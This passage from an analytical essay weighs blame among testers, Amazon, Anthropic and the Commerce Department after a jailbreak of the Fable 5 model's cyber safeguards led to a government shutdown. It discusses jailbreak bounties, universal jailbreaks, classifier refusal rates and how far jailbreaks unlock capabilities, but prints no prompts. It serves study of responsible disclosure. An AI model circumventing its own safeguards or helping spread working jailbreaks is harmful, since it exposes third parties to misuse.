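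Anthropic had a sensible reason for its choice. Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about people without scientific training, who would need correct, detailed answers to nearly every question and couldn't easily tell which answers were wrong. A jailbreak that works on four questions out of ten wouldn't help them much. Willison's criticism is stronger for cybersecurity, where an experienced attacker may need only one working exploit.

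A bounty can also miss what other testers find. Contestants did not find a universal jailbreak in one intermediate version of Anthropic's newer classifiers, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. To Anthropic's credit, Cunningham and colleagues disclose this, though in a footnote.

0DIN checked Anthropic's models with tests that Anthropic didn't design, and found 11 working jailbreaks on Fable 5, compared with 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall gives Anthropic credit for the decline, which weakens the suspicion that independent testers only want to embarrass developers.

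Hall expected the 11 to rise once tens of thousands of researchers in 0DIN's community could try Fable 5. This is plausible, but 0DIN sells jailbreak scanning and so has a commercial interest in the counts. He doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say whether it was the same for each model. Jailbreaks presumably enter the catalogue because they worked on some earlier model, so developers have had time to defend against them. The decline is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models resist old attacks better, but it doesn't show how well they would resist new ones.

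### What hostile users would find anyway

Almost nobody disputes that hostile users attack guardrails. In June, Trump administration officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They concluded that the government should restrict the model. Stamos and his co-signatories were just as worried about foreign adversaries, but concluded that defenders needed the model to find flaws first.

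Step 4 is easy to overstate, because hostile users will certainly try but may not find the same jailbreak. Carlini mentions an attack that let him copy part of a language model through the service its owner sold. Another researcher discovered it independently and published it a week after he did. That shows how quickly experts can duplicate one another's work, but criminals may have less skill or patience. The red-teamers who needed 27 or 100 hours for a universal jailbreak were competing for money in a programme where their attempts were welcome. A government hacking team could easily spend that long, but someone acting on impulse probably wouldn't.

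The existence of hostile users is a strong reason to look for weaknesses and tell the developer, but a much weaker reason to publish a working prompt, which may reach people who would never have found one on their own.

### Attention, hostility to guardrails and lack of appointment

Few people seem to have argued under their own names that nobody should publicise jailbreaks. The closest precedent in software is Scott Culp's 2001 essay against publishing exploits, and he objected to step-by-step instructions, not to research. More recently, by Carlini's account, Zhao wrote on a public chat server with 15,000 members that Carlini, who publishes attacks on AI systems, didn't care about improving security. Carlini had broken several of Zhao's defences, so neither man is an impartial judge of the other.

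A tester can enjoy the work, or want the attention, and still do it responsibly. Carlini admits that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys solving puzzles, but says he also tries to limit the damage. After telling OpenAI about a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, he waited 90 days before publishing it. He also warned the owners of several image collections that an attacker could plant malicious pictures in them, and they added protections before he published.

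A tester's motive matters when other people have to take her word for something. Someone who wants followers has a reason to exaggerate and to publish before a rival does. Someone who thinks models shouldn't have guardrails may not care whether the developer fixes the weakness. Pliny, who has expressed an intense dislike of being told no, is open to this suspicion. But if an independent expert can reproduce a jailbreak, the guardrail has failed regardless of what the tester wanted. A bad motive is a reason to check a result and watch how the tester publishes it, but it doesn't justify ignoring the result.

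In June, administration officials made a cruder argument from motive. Axios reports that they cast Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" after she reviewed Amazon's research. Her politics don't affect whether weaker models could write the same exploit. Anthropic's choice of her as its reviewer was more relevant, but that was only a reason to get a second opinion.

Independent testers don't need an appointment to try a product on sale to the public, any more than a journalist needs one to test a car. Critics also complain that, unlike a government inspector, a stranger posting on X answers to nobody. But whoever appoints a tester can also keep her out, and in September 2026 Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Independent testers are most useful in such cases.

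Because nobody appointed her, a tester is limited in what she may decide alone. Publishing a dangerous prompt exposes other people to a risk they haven't accepted, and she has no authority to accept it for them. She also can't claim the role of a security researcher while ignoring its obligations, which in software normally include giving the maker a chance to respond.

### Bans and filters that affect everyone else

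A successful jailbreak can lead to restrictions on people who had nothing to do with it, as when the June shutdown took Fable 5 away from all its users. AI Village pointed out that many independent and open-source developers use AI coding agents to keep up with newly reported flaws, which attackers are now quicker to exploit. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

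Stricter filters do similar harm. In July Moussouris complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" stop defenders and waste computing power. Stamos feared a longer-lasting effect, telling Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research", and companies that fear punishment may remove abilities that defenders already use.

Better publishing habits wouldn't entirely solve this problem, because Amazon reported its finding privately and the shutdown still followed. CyberScoop cites reports that claims from a second, unnamed researcher had also alarmed the administration. If the researcher was Pliny, public posts may have added to the pressure, though the fuller accounts of the shutdown mention only Amazon's report as the trigger.

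This objection therefore applies to testing as well as to publication. But if testers kept quiet whenever officials might overreact, they would have to hide the most serious weaknesses, since those are the most likely to cause alarm. A tester can reduce the risk of overreaction by reporting how weaker models respond to the same request, so that officials can see how much the jailbreak adds.

Better protection can come with fewer false alarms. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final version of their system flagged only 0.05%, and no tester found a universal jailbreak for it. Red-teaming had exposed the weaknesses that prompted the redesign, though other engineering work probably explains much of the fall in refusals. These figures come from classifiers for weapons questions, and false alarms may be harder to reduce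 this much in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing.

### A capability that exists but is out of reach

Step 6 is true because the developer trained the model, and a jailbreaker doesn't teach it to write exploits or explain chemistry. But a capability can exist without being available to most people, and a tester who posts a working prompt makes it much easier to reach.

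The difference is greatest for universal jailbreaks, which Sharma and colleagues say could let non-experts complete complex scientific work they otherwise couldn't. A tester blamed for making the model dangerous can reasonably reply that it already had the capability, but that is a poor reply if she is blamed for distributing the means to use that capability. The second accusation doesn't apply if she tests privately and tells only the developer, unless the information leaks.

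A jailbreak may also give access to only part of what the model can do. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by giving Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with another. A tester who gets a poor answer may therefore underestimate what the model knows. The gap between the two jailbreak scores also suggests that another attacker could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less, so she shouldn't assume a weakness is harmless because her own jailbreak produced poor answers.

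## Dividing responsibility among tester, developer, government and attacker

The question of who is responsible for a jailbreak can mean who is to blame, who has to put things right or who deserves credit for finding the weakness. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) mentions all three as things people decide when they hold others responsible. Each can have a different answer. An employer may have to pay for damage an employee caused, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Similarly, the developer of a hosted model has to fix a jailbreak, even if the developer was not careless, because nobody else can change the model. A tester can deserve credit for finding a weakness and blame for how she published it.

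### Four questions about blame

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, holds people morally responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. Braham and van Hees likewise require that a person contributed to the outcome and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. For jailbreaks, it also helps to ask whether people did what they should have, because testers, companies and officials can all contribute to harm without doing anything wrong.

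1. Did the person's act make a difference to the outcome?
2. Could she have foreseen that kind of outcome?
3. Did she break a norm that applied to her and that exists to prevent such outcomes?
4. Did she have a reasonable alternative?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, she normally isn't to blame for the outcome. If all the answers are yes, she is to blame, and how much depends mainly on how clearly she could foresee the harm and how easily she could have avoided it.

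The usual test of whether an act made a difference is whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test fails when two people each do enough to cause the outcome. Antony Honoré, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, gives the example of two hunters who shoot the same person at the same moment. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but both are clearly responsible. Thompson finds a similar mistake in the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuses one person, it excuses everyone else who could say it, and nobody is responsible.

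The same goes for a tester who posts a working prompt because another tester was about to. She has a much better defence if the attacker got the prompt somewhere else, because then her post did not contribute to the attack.

A person can be at fault without foreseeing the details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused it but may not deserve blame. But ignorance is a poor excuse if it comes from carelessness. Thompson argues that an executive should know that workers under pressure to finish quickly are more likely to cut corners on safety, even if he can't predict which workers will do it.

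The condition about norms matters because people often break rules that have nothing to do with the harm. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in English criminal law, discusses a case in which an oncoming car swerved into the path of an unlicensed, uninsured driver. The oncoming driver, who was overtired and had taken heroin, died. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the unlicensed driver hadn't caused the death, because there was nothing wrong with the way he drove. Similarly, a jailbreaker who breaks a developer's usage policy isn't automatically responsible for everything that happens afterwards.

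People who say they had no choice usually mean that they didn't like any of their options. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a captain who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain does make a choice, but to be fair we have to judge it against the options he had.

### Many hands and other people's choices

In 1980 Thompson coined "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people contributed to a decision. Blaming only the organisation treats a careless executive and a blameless clerk alike, but individual blame may not account for all the damage, because no single person's mistake was big enough.

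Thompson recommends describing the outcome precisely before asking who is responsible for it. Nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker used Amazon's technique, so the main outcome to explain in June 2026 is the shutdown. Users lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two. Amazon's researchers found the bypass, Andy Jassy told officials about it, Anthropic kept the model running, and Howard Lutnick sent the order. Blaming one of them doesn't reduce the blame another may deserve, so a rash order from Lutnick wouldn't excuse any carelessness by Jassy.

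Each party could point to the free choice of the next person in the chain. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a person is normally relieved of criminal responsibility if someone else exploits a situation that person created through a "free, deliberate, and informed" act. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on this principle in the case of a man who had supplied a drug that another man chose to inject. By the same reasoning, an attacker's decision to use a published jailbreak would relieve the tester of criminal responsibility.

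The philosopher Joel Feinberg disagreed, because he thought that the more predictable a later act is, even a voluntary one, the less it separates the earlier act from the harm. *Novus Actus and Beyond* largely agrees with him, partly because courts don't apply Hart and Honoré's rule consistently. For example, a gunman who uses a hostage as a shield can still be responsible for the death if a police officer shoots the hostage, even though the officer acted freely enough to be liable for negligence.

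Feinberg's approach fits jailbreaks better. In Honoré's example, someone wrongly blocks a path, and a walker has to take a more dangerous route along a canal. If the walker falls in, the person who blocked the path is responsible, but if a passer-by throws him in, most people would blame the passer-by. Nobody keeps paths clear to protect walkers from violent strangers. But testers keep successful prompts private because some readers would choose to misuse them, so a tester who ignores that reason can't use the attacker's free choice as a complete excuse. She still deserves less blame than the attacker, who intended to do harm with the tool she gave him.

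### Pliny and Amazon's researchers

The evidence points to Amazon's report as the trigger for the shutdown, so Pliny's posts probably made no difference and Pliny is not to blame. Pliny presumably broke Anthropic's usage policy, but that breach, like the unlicensed driver's offence, had nothing to do with the shutdown.

Pliny could still deserve blame for making misuse easier, but outsiders can't yet tell whether the jailbreak produced dangerous answers. If the posted answers were as harmless as Anthropic told SecurityWeek, the posts may have misled people about how unsafe the model was, but they didn't endanger anyone. If Pliny had found a way to get dangerous answers and showed others how to do it, a private report would have been a reasonable alternative.

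Amazon's researchers contributed to the shutdown, because officials acted on their finding. But they could hardly have foreseen it, since the US government had never used export controls to withdraw an AI model already in wide public use. Whether they broke a norm depends on whom Amazon told first, which is still disputed. If it was the Commerce Department, Anthropic lost its chance to check the finding before officials saw it. Even then, the researchers would deserve little blame for the shutdown, because a department that receives a bug report can ask questions before taking drastic action.

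The testers also deserve some credit for finding a way past a safeguard, but less for reporting it privately (assuming they did), because people don't usually earn praise for minimally decent behaviour.

### Andy Jassy

Jassy's conversations with officials also mattered. As Herrera and Nolan point out, he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration, so he could have foreseen a harsh reaction, though not the form it would take.

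Jassy did not clearly break any norm. A chief executive who learns of a weakness in a powerful model is entitled to tell the government, and if officials had asked Amazon for feedback, as Politico's source said, he was answering their question. He also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that he was worried about every developer's leading models, which was a reason not to single out Anthropic. But Amazon invests in Anthropic and competes with it, so Jassy needed to be especially careful. He could have sent Bessent the written report and suggested that government specialists try the same requests on other models.

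The press accounts of the call don't give enough detail to show how serious Jassy said the problem was. He did little wrong if he explained that Fable 5 had found flaws the researchers already knew about, but he shares the blame for what followed if he let Bessent think that anybody could now use Mythos's full hacking abilities. Amazon later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence, which helped fix the situation, whoever was to blame.

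### Anthropic

Anthropic had repeatedly said that its Mythos-class models had superhuman hacking skills and were too dangerous to release to the general public. Officials who believed this had good reason to worry when they heard that somebody had bypassed the public version's safeguards. Anthropic's warnings probably contributed to the alarm, as it could have foreseen. But a developer that believes its model is dangerous ought to say so, and blaming Anthropic for an honest warning would encourage others to keep quiet. It would deserve blame if it had exaggerated the danger to attract attention, but its decision to limit Mythos to selected partners suggests that it meant what it said.

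Anthropic was also candid about its safeguards. In its statement of 12 June, the company said that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually and that it had made this clear at launch, so officials couldn't fairly say it had promised perfect safeguards. Its candour doesn't excuse everything, though. Anthropic foresaw that people would jailbreak Fable 5, and publishing that risk didn't mean the potential victims of an attack had accepted it.

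Whether the release was reasonable depends on the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the model within Project Glasswing for longer or waited for the government's new review process. Releasing it early was good for business, as the company had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares, but that doesn't make the release wrong. Anthropic argued that its safeguards reduced Fable 5's risks to roughly those of models already in use. Amazon's finding is consistent with that claim but was a weak test of it. On the known facts, the release seems defensible. It would be much harder to defend if Anthropic had refused a government request to delay it for security reasons. Newswav reports that there was such a request, but a source close to Anthropic says the government didn't object.

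Anthropic is most open to criticism for how it responded to the demand. Even some commentators who thought the order was foolish have argued that the company should have withdrawn Fable 5 while talks continued. Anthropic was judging a complaint about its own product, and it could have reversed a pause at any time. It was probably right that this jailbreak was minor, but the next developer to say so may be wrong, and an established custom of pausing first would help then.

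Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. As of 12 June, officials had given the company only verbal evidence. It objected to recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, arguing that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

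This is a good argument against a permanent recall, but a weaker one against a pause of a few days. Anthropic could have paused Fable 5 under protest, asked for the evidence in writing and announced when it would decide whether to restore access. When Bessent told Dario Amodei that he was making a bad decision, Amodei might not have realised what would happen next. A 90-minute deadline on national security grounds was a much clearer warning, and by then Anthropic could have foreseen that refusing might lead to something worse than a pause.

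Anthropic therefore seems to bear only a small part of the blame for the shutdown. It had no clear legal duty to withdraw the model before the letter arrived. Officials also reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, so they might have pressed Anthropic to continue a voluntary pause for weeks.

### The Commerce Department

Officials had a duty to take the warning seriously, because a trusted company had found a way past the safeguards on a model that its developer considered dangerous without them. If officials had ignored the report and an attacker had used the technique against a bank, people would rightly have blamed the officials.

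But officials didn't have to impose export controls about a day after Jassy's call. Unless they believed an attack was under way, they would have lost little by giving Anthropic the written report and a weekend to answer it. David Sacks says the administration did ask for a fix, but 90 minutes wasn't long enough to build one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the standoff ended after 18 days with one filter aimed at Amazon's technique and a review of the safeguards by the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials could have asked for both without first cutting off every foreign user.

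The order was also a poor match for the problem. It restricted access by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to identify and block only foreign users, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access, including some who might have helped with the repair. The order covered Mythos 5 as well, but that model never had the cyber safeguards that Amazon's researchers got past on Fable 5, so the jailbreak gave officials no new reason to restrict it.

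Officials also have to stay within the law. There are doubts about the powers cited in Lutnick's letter, and the order might also have failed under the First Amendment because, as Herrera and Nolan point out, courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

The government may have had reasons for the order that it hasn't made public. Some officials were already worried about who had access to Mythos, which could explain why the order included Mythos 5. Semafor reported a claim that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If the claim was true, restricting Mythos 5 quickly would be much easier to defend, and officials may have withheld details to protect a source. But it would be a weaker reason to restrict Fable 5, which had safeguards that Mythos 5 lacked.

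On the public evidence, the Commerce Department deserves most of the blame for the shutdown, because it made the final decision and had several milder options. Secret evidence could change that conclusion, but someone with access to it, such as a congressional committee, would have to check.

Officials also had no established procedure to follow, and Anthropic pointed out in its account of the affair that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. Thompson would put named people in charge of the process, so that everybody knows whom to hold responsible next time. He thinks they need to be knowledgeable and independent. CAISI has the knowledge, but its staff might find it hard to contradict the department they work for. Thompson also warns against reforming an institution without judging the individuals involved, and criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks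 for doing so. A better procedure for jailbreak reports wouldn't settle whether Lutnick acted reasonably in June.

### Two hypothetical attacks

Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak for a restricted model and posts the working prompt on X without telling the developer. A week later, a criminal copies it and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

The criminal deserves the most blame, since he chose to attack a hospital. The tester deserves serious blame too, because her post gave him the means and she could have foreseen that somebody would misuse it. She also ignored the norm of warning the developer, although reporting the prompt privately would have taken little effort. If she had posted it because she wanted somebody to carry out an attack, she would deserve much more blame. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains that courts often hold people responsible for harm they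 intended, even when it comes about in an unlikely way.

The developer had no chance to block this jailbreak before the tester posted it. The developer's share of the blame depends on whether its safeguards were reasonable for such a dangerous model, and on what it did during the week between the post and the attack. It has to start on a fix as soon as it learns of the prompt, even if it did nothing wrong.

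Now suppose the tester first sends the developer a full report and two reminders. She hears nothing for 90 days, so she posts the same prompt, and the criminal attacks the hospital as before.

| Question about the tester | Posted without notice | Posted after 90 days of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Did her act make a difference? | Yes, the criminal copied her prompt | Yes, for the same reason |
| Could she foresee the harm? | Yes | Yes, and she had reason to think the jailbreak still worked |
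| Did she break a norm? | Yes, she gave no warning | She gave enough warning, but may have published too much |
| Did she have a reasonable alternative? | Yes, a private report | Yes, but her private reports had failed |

The tester is less to blame in this version because she gave the developer 90 days, which is as long as Google Project Zero normally allows for a software flaw and twice as long as CERT/CC allows. But the prompt is just as dangerous on day 90 as it was on day one. She could have taken it to a safety institute, or published only its success rate and the date of her report. If she skipped those steps, she still deserves some blame for the attack. If she had published only those two facts and the criminal had worked out the prompt himself, it would be hard to blame her at all.

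The developer's position changes more, because it now had a description of the exact weakness and three months to deal with it. Many other people also failed to prevent the attack, but most had no duty to prevent it. Braham and van Hees discuss a similar puzzle in which someone promises to water a plant and lets it die. The Queen of England didn't water it either, but she isn't responsible. A developer that invites jailbreak reports and then ignores one is like the person who made the promise.

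The developer might object that the tester's free decision to publish came between the developer's neglect and the attack. On Feinberg's view this is a weak excuse, because the developer should have expected the tester to publish. Security researchers commonly do so when a company ignores them.

The developer's neglect would matter even if the tester had never published anything. If the criminal had discovered the jailbreak himself on day 60, the tester would have played no part in the attack, but the developer would still have had two months to prevent it. The developer would deserve less blame if it had read her report and tried but failed to block the jailbreak, though it would still have to explain why it left the model open to everyone.
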